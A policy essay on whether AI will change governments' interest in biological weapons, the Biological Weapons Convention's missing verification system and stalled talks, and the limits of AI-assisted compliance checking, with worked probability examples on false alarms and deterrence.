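Governments start biological weapons programs so rarely that even a large effect from AI would take a long time to notice. Poor Toulabi's comparison covered seven decisions to start one between 1946 and 2010, or about one a decade. If such decisions come at random at that rate, a given decade has a 37 percent chance of having none. If AI doubled the rate, the chance would still be 14 percent. Ten years without a new program would therefore be only modest evidence against the idea that AI increases demand. It would also be hard to confirm that no program had begun, because governments would probably hide any they started.

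AI may also differ from earlier advances such as gene editing and cheap DNA sequencing. Those gave scientists better tools, but a government still needed people who could use them. AI could supply some of that skill, which most past programs lacked. In an October 2025 article, Cross and Carus called AI's effect on the threat "untested and unproven" and knew of no public test in which anyone had tried AI's advice in practice. The laboratory trial with 153 beginners has since provided such a test, and its participants gained little. That result supports Cross and Carus on beginners, but it is much weaker evidence about the trained scientists a government would employ.

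The strongest part of their argument, that the weapons have little value, doesn't depend on the pace of technology. A critic would have to show that some governments already value the weapons highly, or that AI will give them a reason to.

### What specialists thought in 2025

Bajema and Zarka interviewed people who study these weapons, sent out a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and held a workshop where participants discussed the results and possible future scenarios. Between 29 and 53 people answered each of the core questions on biological weapons. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries, and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency sponsored the study.

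The interviewees widely believed that AI does not fundamentally change whether most actors would want to develop or use biological weapons, even if it lowers some barriers for the less skilled. They thought analysts tend to expect too much innovation from hostile groups and governments, which usually stay with methods they know. They also noted that biological weapons compete with conventional weapons, which are easier to obtain and control. The survey's respondents described AI as an accelerator rather than an equaliser, meaning that it helps those who already have skill and resources more than others.

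This appears to support Cross and Carus, but the finding about "most actors" covers terrorist groups and weak states as well as capable ones, and Bajema and Zarka find that states with strong scientific expertise have the most to gain. Only about two dozen states have ever had a program, so it would be historically significant if two or three capable governments changed their minds, and the finding would still be true of most actors.

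The study is also unclear about who gains most. One passage names states with robust expertise and resources, but the discussion of biological and chemical weapons names "mid-level" actors, such as scientists who lack knowledge of weapons. Many countries have good civilian biologists but nobody who has worked on biological weapons. If AI helps mid-level actors most, far more governments could benefit than if it mainly helps states with weapons experience.

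The specialists know the history and the technical obstacles well, but predicting what a foreign government will want is a different skill, and specialists have misjudged governments' intentions before, as in Iraq. Bajema and Zarka give no figure for how many interviewees agreed about intent. They reasonably chose people who advise governments because so little hard evidence exists, but such people may share assumptions with the officials they advise.

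The specialists' views on what AI can do are also dated. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI systems now match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, though the overall effect on risk remains very uncertain. Volz reports in a September 2026 New York Times story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, that Anthropic considers its current models better at complex scientific work than last year's models, which it had judged unable to give meaningful help with dangerous biological research.

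Bajema and Zarka wrote that their assessment could change quickly, and that AI would matter much more if it could work through robots or advance science on its own. GPT-5's work with an automated laboratory is a limited step towards both. Better models are a good reason to revise the specialists' estimates of *p* and *C*, but a weaker reason to revise their views on intent, because a model that plans better experiments doesn't give a government a new use for the weapon.

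### Fear of a rival's AI

A government might start a program because it feared a rival, even if it had previously seen little use for biological weapons. Nathan Paxton makes this argument about the United States and China in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* (24 September 2026). He starts from the political scientist Robert Jervis's finding that leaders tend to assume the worst about a rival, and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. American politicians and AI executives want to keep the country's lead in AI and deny China the benefits. The Belfer Center likewise says the United States must preserve its lead in AI and biotechnology. Chinese leaders might see this as a threat and become more suspicious that the United States wants biological weapons. If they responded with preparations of their own, American officials could become more suspicious too.

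Paxton presents this as a possibility, not something that has happened. But reactions to Anthropic's report on suspicious biological research show how easily people can see hostile intent in ambiguous work. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) describes the report's five cases as users hiding their countries while asking for help to enhance pathogens or toxins. Hiding a country is weak evidence of a weapons program, because Anthropic blocks some regions and scientists there would have to hide their location to use Claude for anything. Anthropic also reported that the scientists had disguised the purpose of their research, which is more suspicious.

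In one case, Volz reports, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for research that would make a virus more harmful, and Anthropic could tell the work was for a military research institute. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on such threats, said the company did not know whether anyone intended to make a weapon. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who had read the report in advance, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI.

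Weber may have been right, but the published evidence doesn't establish that he was. He also said that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop banned biological weapons, which goes further than the State Department's 2025 findings on China. The Washington Times had similarly gone beyond the evidence on China's use of AI. Weber wants to limit the most capable models to trusted researchers and exclude researchers from all three countries. That might slow a weapons program, but if Paxton is right, Chinese leaders could see it as another sign of hostility.

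Cross and Carus doubt that suspicion of this kind will start an arms race. They write that no state has recently started a program in response to another's alleged one. American accusations against Russia and North Korea are a better test than Russia's accusations, which are widely disbelieved, because the US government and many of its allies believe the Russian and North Korean programs exist. There is no public evidence that the United States or any of these allies has started an offensive program in response.

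But those governments have other ways to protect themselves, including nuclear weapons and alliances. Governments without such protection might respond differently. Cross and Carus accept that fear of an enemy's biological weapons led some states to acquire their own, especially before the BWC came into force. Most of the programs in Poor Toulabi's comparison began in states with a biologically armed rival.

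A frightened government would still have to decide that a biological weapon was a good response, and Cross and Carus find no evidence that governments think so today. A secret weapon cannot deter an enemy, and it does nothing to protect people from disease. Better vaccines and earlier detection of outbreaks would do more to protect them. So a government that feared a rival's use of AI in biology would probably expand its defensive research before it considered a weapon. That could make the rival more suspicious, because defensive research can look like weapons work.

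## Why does the Biological Weapons Convention have no inspections, and where do the talks stand?

The governments that negotiated the BWC in the early 1970s deliberately left out inspections. The Soviet Union refused to let foreign inspectors onto its territory, and Western governments doubted that anyone could verify a ban on biological weapons. The United States and Britain had already given up their own biological weapons and thought such weapons had little military value, so they worried less about cheating than they would have with nuclear weapons. Members have been trying to add a system of checks since 1991. They came closest in 2001, and the current talks reached their last scheduled week in December 2026.

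### What the treaty offers instead

Under Article V, members promise to consult one another about any problem, and any member can call a meeting of all the others to discuss a suspicion. Only Cuba and Russia have done so. Cuba called a meeting in 1997 over the crop pest it said an American aircraft had spread, and Russia called one in 2022 over the laboratories in Ukraine. Neither meeting reached a conclusion about the accusation. These meetings have no power to send anyone to the site, so they can consider only what governments choose to present.

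Article VI lets a member complain to the UN Security Council, which can start an investigation that all BWC members have promised to cooperate with. The complaint should include all possible evidence, but a government that wants an investigation usually lacks evidence. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. They include Russia, which the United States accuses of violating the treaty, and China, about which it has concerns. The other three are the United States, Britain and France, whose votes against Russia's 2022 complaint would have blocked it even if it had won more support.

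Since 1987 members have also exchanged yearly reports, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), on subjects such as high-security laboratories, biodefense research, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and past weapons programs. For most of that time, fewer than half of the members reported each year, though the share has recently risen to somewhat more than half. At a meeting in August 2025, Bhutan suggested that the main obstacle was a lack of resources rather than of political will, according to analyst Richard Guthrie's report *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025). That is plausible for small countries, so a missing report is weak evidence that a state has a weapons program. Submitted reports may not be strong evidence either, since the Soviet Union took part in the exchange in the late 1980s while running the largest biological weapons program in history.

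The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack if any UN member asks. This power comes from the General Assembly, so no state can veto an investigation, though investigators still need a government's permission to enter its territory. The power covers only the use of weapons, so a government could develop and stockpile them for decades without giving the Secretary-General grounds to investigate. The best-known investigation, in Syria in 2013, confirmed an attack with sarin, a chemical weapon, but no investigation has confirmed a biological attack.

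In October 2026, Russia and 17 other countries called on Secretary-General António Guterres to review this mechanism, according to the Russian state news outlet Sputnik (*Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism*, 2026). Its procedures date from the 1980s, so there may be good reasons to update them. But a review could also weaken the mechanism, which is the only international way to investigate a biological attack without the risk of a veto. At the August 2025 meeting, some governments said they did not want the mechanism affected until the BWC had its own working verification system.

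### The expert study and the chemical model

In 1991 BWC members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was scientifically and technically possible. In September 1993 the group reported on 21 possible measures, some on-site and others carried out from a distance, and concluded that some would help strengthen the treaty. CBW Events writes that nobody has thoroughly examined the scientific and technical side of the question since. The most recent full study therefore predates gene editing, cheap DNA sequencing and modern AI.

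The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, was an obvious model for BWC inspections. Its members declare relevant chemicals and plants, international inspectors visit routinely, and any member can demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of a site in another member's country. The organisation that runs this system employs about 500 people. Its inspectors can compare how much of a chemical enters a plant with how much leaves, but this does not work well in biology because living organisms reproduce and die. Donald Mahley, who led the American delegation to the later BWC talks, complained in 2010 that the chemical treaty had been an "albatross" around their neck, as Dando and Whitby (2025) recount. The chemical system also has gaps. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, and Syria hid weapons from the inspectors. But the inspectors have confirmed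 the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, and the BWC has nobody who could do the same.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1994 BWC members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding addition to the treaty, called a protocol. The talks began in 1995, and after six years the delegates still disagreed on several important points. On 30 March 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, released a complete draft that proposed a compromise on each point. The draft was 210 pages long and relied on declarations, visits and investigations, according to the Arms Control Association.

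Each member would have had to declare the sites and activities that posed the greatest potential threat. Inspectors would have visited some declared sites at random, and could have made further visits if consultations did not resolve questions about a declaration. A member that suspected a violation could have asked for an investigation anywhere, including at undeclared sites.

Some delegates wanted the random visits to confirm that declarations were accurate, while others wanted them only to make a country's activities more open. The Arms Control Association's *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed* explains that the draft settled on the aim of increasing "confidence" in the declarations. This was weaker than confirming them and made the draft easier to criticise as a means of verification.

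On 25 July 2001 Mahley told the group that the United States would not support the draft, even with changes. His main objection was that the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001, official text of the speech). He also said it would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Kellerhals (2001), in *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says*, reported that the government wanted to protect its preparations against biological attack and international export controls.

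Two weeks earlier, another State Department official, Edward Lacey, had told Congress that the BWC was "inherently difficult to verify". He said national intelligence was "essential to detect BWC cheating" because only it could provide some of the necessary evidence (Lacey 2001). But American intelligence was an unreliable alternative to inspections. It had badly underestimated the Soviet program, and two years later it was wrong about Iraq. In June 2001 Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld said that 13 countries were seeking a biological weapons capability, as the Arms Control Association noted at the time. Poor Toulabi counts only 11 states that pursued or possessed the weapons from 1946 to 2010, although "seeking a capability" may be a broader category than pursuing the weapons.

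Supporters of the protocol replied that its purpose was to deter cheating by making governments less sure that they could hide it. A government that refused to let inspectors in would also give other states reason to suspect it. James Leonard, who had worked on the original treaty, conceded that the draft had clear imperfections but argued in testimony to Congress that completing it would still make the United States more secure.

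Both sides could have been right about detection, because a visit can deter a government without telling outsiders much. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a country has a secret program, and that a visit would expose one in five such programs and never raise a false alarm. If inspectors visit and find nothing, the chance that the country has a program is still

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 8%

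The visit has hardly reassured anyone, which was the American complaint. But for a government considering a program, the chance of exposure would rise by up to 20 percentage points. If exposure meant a loss of 50, as in the previous section's examples, the government's expected loss would rise by as much as 10, which could be enough to change its decision. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how often visits under the protocol would have exposed a program. If they had exposed only one program in a hundred, they would have done little to deter governments either.

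The draft contained rules to protect confidential information, and chemical companies had hosted inspections under similar rules since 1997. Biotechnology companies had more reason to worry about inspections, because a competitor could grow a valuable organism from a tiny sample. Inspectors at a biodefense laboratory might also learn which diseases a country was least prepared for. Limits on what inspectors could see and take away would have reduced both risks but made violations harder to find.

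Countries also disagreed about export controls, a dispute that had less to do with inspection. Article X of the BWC promises members the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Many developing countries thought richer countries' export controls broke this promise, and wanted the protocol to limit them. The United States and other exporters wanted to keep deciding for themselves which sales were too dangerous.

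It is unclear whether the protocol would have succeeded without the American rejection, or whether other governments would have blocked it later. Pearson, Dando and Sims point out in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that in the two days before Mahley spoke, delegates representing more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had supported Tóth's draft as the basis for a decision. But those states had not necessarily accepted its contents. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, China, Cuba and Pakistan had insisted that the older, unfinished text was still the only basis for negotiation. China called parts of Tóth's version "one-sided", including the rules for visits and for deciding on investigations.

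The group worked by consensus, meaning a single objection could block a decision, so it could not continue without the United States. That December the American delegation proposed ending the group's mandate, and the BWC's review conference was suspended for a year. For the next two decades members discussed how to carry out the treaty at home but did not negotiate on verification. The group's 1994 mandate still formally exists.

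### The working group of 2022

Members hold a review conference about every five years. At the ninth, in December 2022, they set up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the BWC, with 15 days of meetings a year until the end of 2026. It covers seven topics:

- international cooperation and assistance
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
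- national implementation, such as laws and laboratory rules
- help for a member that suffers a biological attack
- organisation and finance

The conference also asked the group to design two permanent mechanisms. One would help countries get training, equipment and other assistance for the peaceful use of biology. The other would review new science and technology and advise members on what it means for the treaty. Its committee of up to 25 experts would write reports for a larger body open to every member. This would give the BWC its first standing means of assessing developments such as AI, which members have so far reviewed mainly at conferences held every five years.

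The two mechanisms are politically linked. Many developing countries care most about assistance, while many richer ones care more about security, so each side has reason to withhold agreement until it gets what it wants. In late 2024, members considered holding a special conference to create both mechanisms early. CBW Events reports that Russia stopped the plan near the end of the December session by interpreting the group's mandate in a way the plan's supporters rejected.

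The review conference had asked the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but the group missed that date. When its December session closed, delegates had agreed on about half of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). The chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, scheduled an extra session for February, and by the end of it delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on about 75 percent of the text. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) puts the figure at 93.5 percent after the August session.

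That percentage may make the group look closer to success than it is. Delegates settled the easier passages first, and no government has to stand by the parts it accepted unless they all agree on the whole report.

The remaining disputes are also mostly about power and money rather than wording. Some governments want every decision in the new bodies to require consensus, while others object that this would give each state a veto. Members disagree about whether their annual meeting should be able to make decisions or should leave everything important to a review conference. The argument over exports has also returned, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the control of transfers as still deeply contested after August. That month, the United States also opposed letting donors outside the BWC, such as the European Union, contribute to the assistance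 fund.

CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected to the general direction of the draft in recent sessions. Guthrie describes Iran's objections as substantive and Russia's as procedural, but says outsiders have little idea what either government wants from the BWC. Their objections could come from a wish to avoid scrutiny, anger over sanctions, or hostility towards the Western governments that favour the draft.

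### What the draft would do about verification

The draft would not create inspections. It would create another working group, open to all members, to spend several years discussing verification. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the version that Meyer circulated that October, set out what the new group would consider:

- checks at a site and from a distance
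- compulsory declarations
- ways to investigate an alleged violation quickly
- the effect of new science and technology on verification
- a possible new organisation to run the system

The plan also encouraged countries to hold practice inspections with industry and share what they learned. These could be the most useful part of the plan, because they would test whether inspectors can find what they are looking for without exposing trade secrets. Governments could begin them without waiting for a treaty.

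The draft proposed 20 days of meetings a year. CBW Events reports an initial estimate of $600,000 a year for them, about 30 percent of the BWC's annual budget, which puts the whole budget at about $2 million. An inspection system would cost far more than these meetings. The treaty's support unit has three permanent posts and a fourth that members have approved only until 2027.

Members agree that the new group should exist but disagree about its aim. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the United States wanted the group to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Other delegations wanted verification to cover the whole treaty, including the promise of peaceful cooperation in Article X. That would let a country complain about a refused export in the same system that checks for weapons.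 The narrower aim would be more useful for detecting secret programs, but some governments may accept inspections only if they get something in return. In August the delegates settled most of the text on the group's aim with a compromise based on the wording of Article I.

Delegations also disagree about whether checks must be legally binding. The October 2025 draft repeated a phrase from the 2022 mandate, "possible legally-binding measures", which left the question open. Some delegations think only binding checks can work, because a government with something to hide would refuse voluntary ones. Others think voluntary measures could usefully add to a binding core. The United States questioned the phrase about legally binding measures in August 2026, although President Trump had proposed an AI-based verification system for the treaty in September 2025.

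Under the October 2025 draft, the new group would report to the eleventh review conference, which members expect to hold in 2032. If that conference approved a binding system, governments would still have to finish negotiating and ratify it. A government that started a program in 2027 would therefore face no BWC inspectors for at least five years, and probably much longer. Until then, agreement on the draft would do little to raise *q*, the government's chance of exposure. Agreement could still matter to a government that planned to run a program for decades and believed inspections would eventually come.

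### The last session and the 2027 conference

The working group's last planned session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, and UNODA scheduled it to end on 11 December. On the first day, Guterres told delegates in a video message that AI and biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that Guterres said the treaty lacks a permanent body to assess science, a dedicated mechanism for cooperation and a way to verify compliance. The draft would fill the first two gaps but leave verification to the new working group.

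If the delegates agree on a report, it will go to the tenth review conference in 2027, where members will again need consensus to put it into effect. Meyer wants members to be able to start some measures immediately rather than spend another five years designing them. The two mechanisms are the most likely candidates because delegates have already negotiated much of their detail.

If the talks fail, the ban and the existing procedures will remain in force, but the 2027 conference will have much less to decide. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding". In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie doubts that many governments would pay for four more years of talks after such a failure. Both want the talks to succeed and were speaking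 before a deadline, so they had reason to stress the danger. Even so, after the failure in 2001, members took 21 years to put verification back on their agenda.

Guthrie has also heard individual delegates ask whether a different forum might be better, and thinks the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice. The Protocol has no equivalent of the Convention's Article X, so governments could improve investigations of alleged attacks without first settling the argument over exports and assistance. But because the Protocol bans only use, investigators working under it would have no reason to visit a secret laboratory until someone had used a weapon made there.

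## Can compliance be checked if programs become smaller, and can AI help?

Even if BWC members agreed to inspections, inspectors would still have to tell a weapons laboratory from a civilian one. This is one reason Tristan Volpe places biotechnology in a "dead zone" for arms control. The idea comes from a study he did with Jane Vaynman of why governments managed to limit some weapons technologies from the past 150 years but not others, which he summarises in the NTI collection.

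An arms control agreement has to reveal enough for each side to catch the other cheating without exposing unrelated secrets. Volpe and Vaynman argue that two features of a technology determine how hard this is. One is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. The other is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to examine a site closely, and when the technology is also highly integrated, they will see things that have nothing to do with the treaty.

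| | Military use easy to recognise | Military use hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Low integration | Few obstacles to checking, as with long-range ballistic missiles | Close inspection is necessary but acceptable, as with nuclear fuel |
| High integration | Close inspection is risky but less necessary, as with many conventional weapons | Dead zone: close inspection is both necessary and risky, as with biotechnology and cyber weapons |

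Nuclear technology, like biotechnology, is hard to sort into peaceful and military uses. But nuclear plants are usually isolated sites, and a full inspection of one reveals little about the rest of a country's military power. An inspector checking for biological weapons might have to enter drug companies, university laboratories and the institutes that prepare a country's defences against disease.

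Volpe finds that the BWC is the only formal arms control agreement on any dead-zone technology, and it has no verification system. He suggests that no treaty might have been better than an unverified one. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research is a reason to disagree, since she found that hiding programs because of the treaty made them work badly.

Biotechnology's integration into civilian industry explains the failure of the 2001 protocol better than it explains the original treaty's lack of inspections. Modern genetic engineering dates from 1973, a year after the BWC opened for signature, but by 2000 regulators had approved more than 125 genetically engineered drugs. In 1972 the Soviet refusal to admit inspectors was probably a bigger obstacle than the biotechnology industry. The dead zone may be less absolute than its name implies, since confidentiality rules like those in the 2001 draft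 could reduce the risk to companies, although they would not make a weapons laboratory easier to recognise.

### What smaller programs would change

AI could make both problems worse. Volpe notes that a few large programs had distinctive features, such as stockpiles of pathogens and vehicles to deliver them, while most small ones were hidden among defensive research. A program that needed fewer people and less space would have fewer such features. It might also leave more of its evidence in computer records. Volpe puts large AI models in the dead zone, and an innocent company would have to reveal some of its most valuable secrets to show an inspector its laboratory's work with one.

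The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) argues that the traditional methods of listing dangerous pathogens and inspecting facilities are increasingly inadequate. The criticism is most convincing for lists, because a list cannot include an organism that nobody has designed yet. Inspections would still be useful if inspectors had a reason to visit a particular building.

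Most programs were small before AI, so AI would mainly weaken checks that already worked poorly. The usefulness of satellite images depends heavily on a program's size. Purchase records reflect how much material a program uses more than how many people it employs, so they could remain useful if robots replaced technicians.

Investigations of outbreaks and attacks depend least on a program's size. At Sverdlovsk, the evidence came from the victims' bodies and where they had been, so it would have been the same whether the laboratory employed ten people or a thousand. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, describes techniques in microbial forensics (the study of a microbe for clues to its origin) that were not available during the protocol talks, and mentions new ways to use publicly available information. But forensic evidence usually appears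 only after an accident or an attack, too late to prevent the harm.

One of the two ways Volpe suggests around the dead zone is to control a narrow part of a technology that is easier to recognise. In 1987 a group of governments agreed to restrict exports of large, long-range drones, but by 2012 the restrictions covered only 7 percent of drone systems because smaller ones had taken over the market. The Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries, has coordinated controls on biological and chemical supplies since 1985. Like the drone agreement, it has no formal means of verification. If AI makes ordinary equipment more useful to a weapons program, controls on specialised equipment could become less relevant in the same way.

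The alternative is to regulate behaviour that everyone can observe. The United States has promoted a norm against destroying satellites in tests, because any country that tracks objects in space can see the debris. In biology, an outbreak is visible but its cause may not be, so Volpe wants international organisations to become much better at telling an attack from a natural outbreak.

### The American proposal for AI verification

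On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised diplomats because the United States had opposed or avoided verification negotiations for most of the time since 2001. The Russian government called the idea "brilliant".

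Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament researcher with 29 years' experience of BWC meetings, was sceptical. In The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), he points out that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and that the White House and State Department published no plan. Zanders expected a real initiative to produce at least a working paper for the BWC meetings that December, but the American delegation submitted none.

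It did hold a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, listed ways that AI could support the treaty:

- helping governments complete their yearly confidence-building reports (CBMs)
- flagging research that might be a problem
- monitoring supply chains
- detecting and investigating biological incidents
- improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA

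DiNanno turned to verification in his last paragraph but did not connect it with AI. According to The Trench, officials from three other departments then described uses of AI in medicine and disease monitoring, but hardly mentioned verification. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how the United States would make sure the system worked and people could trust it, the speakers avoided the question.

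Zanders is right that the event did not describe a verification system. Most of the items on DiNanno's list would help governments carry out the treaty at home or respond to an attack. Only some, such as flagging research, could help one country check another's compliance.

Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, accepts most of the technical criticism but thinks it overlooks the politics. In Fluegel's view, AI will not solve the verification problem by itself, but an American president's interest is rare and valuable. Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, proposes that diplomats offer the administration a way to export American AI, which it already wants to do. Poorer countries could use the technology for medical research and for their CBM reports. This would also address their complaint that richer members neglect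 the treaty's promise of peaceful cooperation.

This is a sensible way to get some benefit from a vague proposal, though mostly in better reporting and more cooperation. Fluegel also warned that the opportunity would be lost without quick action. The United States did not commit to a particular system or date at the Geneva event eleven days later.

The United States had not submitted a paper on the system when the August 2026 session of the BWC talks opened. The only working paper submitted by then, CBW Events reports, was from Iran, about attacks on medical and biological facilities. India suggested at that session that any verification should apply to all members in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner". An AI system built by one government would have trouble meeting that standard unless other governments could examine how it worked and what data it used.

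### What AI could do for inspectors and analysts

The simplest use of AI would be to read the CBM reports that governments already submit. The treaty's support unit reported in 2023 that the summary forms in these reports were sometimes incomplete or did not match the longer forms attached to them. A language model could translate the reports, compare each one with earlier years, and list contradictions for a person to examine. Many would be clerical errors, but finding even those would make the reports more useful.

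AI could also compare a country's declarations with other evidence. Kathleen Vogel, writing for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, suggests using scientific papers, patents, procurement and financial records, satellite images, and data on energy use and emissions. A sudden rise in a company's purchases, or an institute's new interest in an unusual subject, might justify a question. AI should also be able to analyse verification data faster and on a larger scale than people alone could, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review.

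UN inspectors compared Iraq's declarations with its suppliers' records by hand, and software could probably make such comparisons much faster. But AI cannot supply records that governments and companies refuse to share.

Vogel identifies two further limits. AI works with recorded information, so it is poorly suited to judging tacit skill. Two institutes may own the same machines and publish similar papers even though only one has a team that could make a weapon. AI also has limited ability to infer intent, and compliance with the treaty depends on intent.

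The results can also be wrong in less obvious ways. Vogel warns that someone could corrupt the data a system uses, and that language models sometimes invent facts. She recommends combining AI with human analysts so that each can compensate for the other's weaknesses. An analyst who has to trace every claim to a document would catch many invented facts. False documents are a harder problem, because even an accurate summary of them could mislead.

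### Why most alarms would be false

An accurate tool can still produce mostly false alarms if it searches for something rare. In a hypothetical example, five of 10,000 biological laboratories work for secret weapons programs. An AI tool flags 90 percent of the illicit laboratories and wrongly flags 1 percent of the legitimate ones, which is probably better than any existing tool could do.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
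|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Legitimate | 99.95 | 9,895.05 | 9,995 |
| Total | 104.45 | 9,895.55 | 10,000 |

The fractions are averages. The chance that a flagged laboratory is illicit is

4.5 / 104.45 ≈ 4.3%

About 100 of the 104 flags are false, because there are so many legitimate laboratories that wrongly flagging even 1 percent of them produces far more flags than five illicit laboratories can.

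The tool would still be useful. Before the search, each laboratory had a 0.05 percent chance of being illicit, and a flagged laboratory is about 86 times as likely to be. Analysts could concentrate on 104 laboratories instead of 10,000. They could ask what each laboratory had ordered and why, who paid for its work, and whether its government's declaration was complete. Most of the 104 would presumably have good answers.

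However, a flag would be a poor basis for an accusation. A government that publicly accused all 104 laboratories would be wrong about roughly 100 of them, and other countries would soon stop listening. A government that publicised only the flags in hostile countries could do even more harm. A score from an AI system could also make the kind of reasoning that preceded the invasion of Iraq look more precise than it is.

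A second check would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first tool's. If it were as accurate as the first tool, it would confirm about four of the illicit laboratories and only one legitimate laboratory, so about 80 percent of the laboratories flagged twice would be illicit. But a second AI tool that read the same records would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. If it confirmed half of the false alarms, only about 7 percent of the laboratories flagged twice would be illicit. An interview or a visit would be better than another algorithm because it would produce new evidence.

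Smaller programs would make the problem worse. If they left so few traces that the tool flagged only 30 percent of illicit laboratories, it would correctly flag one or two and raise roughly 100 false alarms. The absence of a flag would also be weaker evidence that a laboratory was compliant.

Nobody could be confident of the 90 percent figure anyway. Researchers would have to test the tool on many known weapons programs to measure it, but there have been only about two dozen, and most ended before modern digital records existed. Exercises with invented programs could provide some evidence, but they would test whether the tool finds what its designers imagine a program looks like.

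Bijl and colleagues propose the INTENT framework, which uses indicators of technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. This seems a reasonable way to follow up when a laboratory is flagged, because the laboratory's owners can answer questions about oversight and openness with evidence. A government might also find it easier to admit negligence than a crime. But a well-run weapons program could have excellent oversight, so good management doesn't prove a peaceful purpose.

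### Making secrecy harder and exposure more costly

Checks can influence a government without proving its guilt. Of the measures Yassif, Korol and Kane propose, transparency and attribution (tracing an outbreak to its source) mainly raise *q*, the chance of exposure, while agreed consequences for violators raise *L*, the loss from exposure.

These measures reinforce one another because a government's expected loss is *q* multiplied by *L*. In the earlier example of a security service that wanted a poison, the program was worth 2.5, with a 5 percent chance of exposure (*q*) and a loss of 50 (*L*). Doubling either *q* or *L* would reduce the program's value to zero. Raising both by about 41 percent would have the same effect and might be easier. But if violators suffered no loss, even certain exposure would not deter them.

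To improve transparency, Yassif and colleagues would first update the CBM forms, train countries to complete them and give the treaty's support unit the means to analyse them. Even these steps are hard to agree on. According to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates argued in February 2026 over whether their report should list past proposals for improving the forms, and reached no conclusion.

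Governments can also invite foreign experts to review their laboratories and safety rules. France proposed these peer reviews in 2011, and 35 countries had taken part in such exercises by 2024. Yassif and colleagues suggest rewarding institutions that volunteer for closer assessments with faster regulatory approval, research funding or cheaper insurance. Also writing for NTI, Clarisse Bertherat and colleagues at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research point out that the host chooses the reviewers and decides what they see. A favorable review is therefore weak evidence about the rest of a country's research. Peer reviews would reveal more if they became so common that a country's refusal to host one stood out.

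Bertherat and colleagues warn that governments may also misuse transparency by taking isolated facts out of context and using them for disinformation, as in the 2026 release about the Ukrainian laboratories. They conclude that transparency needs a trusted way to clarify information and a way to investigate any remaining suspicions.

### How much can attribution deter?

The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged biological attack, but Yassif and colleagues see a gap when an outbreak could be natural, accidental or deliberate. A country may hesitate to allege an attack without strong evidence, and the World Health Organization's main expertise is in natural outbreaks. NTI has proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism, a small permanent team under the Secretary-General that would collect and analyse data on such outbreaks. The team could deter an attacker who hoped to pass off an attack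 as natural, and could prevent a false accusation by showing that a suspicious outbreak was natural.

Gregory Lewis, who formerly led biosecurity research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has tried to estimate how much good attribution would deter governments. He points out that it matters only to an attacker who wants to stay hidden. A state that used a weapon openly, or wanted its enemies to recognise its work, would have nothing to fear from it. He guesses that covert attack accounts for about half of the motive for pursuing biological weapons, and that effective attribution could remove at best half of that:

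0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

Allowing for other difficulties, he estimates that it would reduce biological weapons activity worldwide by 10 to 25 percent, though he calls his reasoning speculative. If Cross and Carus are right that small covert operations are almost the only remaining use for these weapons, the covert share should be larger. With a share of 80 percent, the upper limit would be 40 percent.

But the repeated poisonings blamed on Russia suggest that attribution has been a disappointing deterrent to assassination. Gregory Lewis thinks that Russia may even want people to recognise its poisons, because recognition intimidates other dissidents and defectors. If so, better forensic evidence would help Russia intimidate them.

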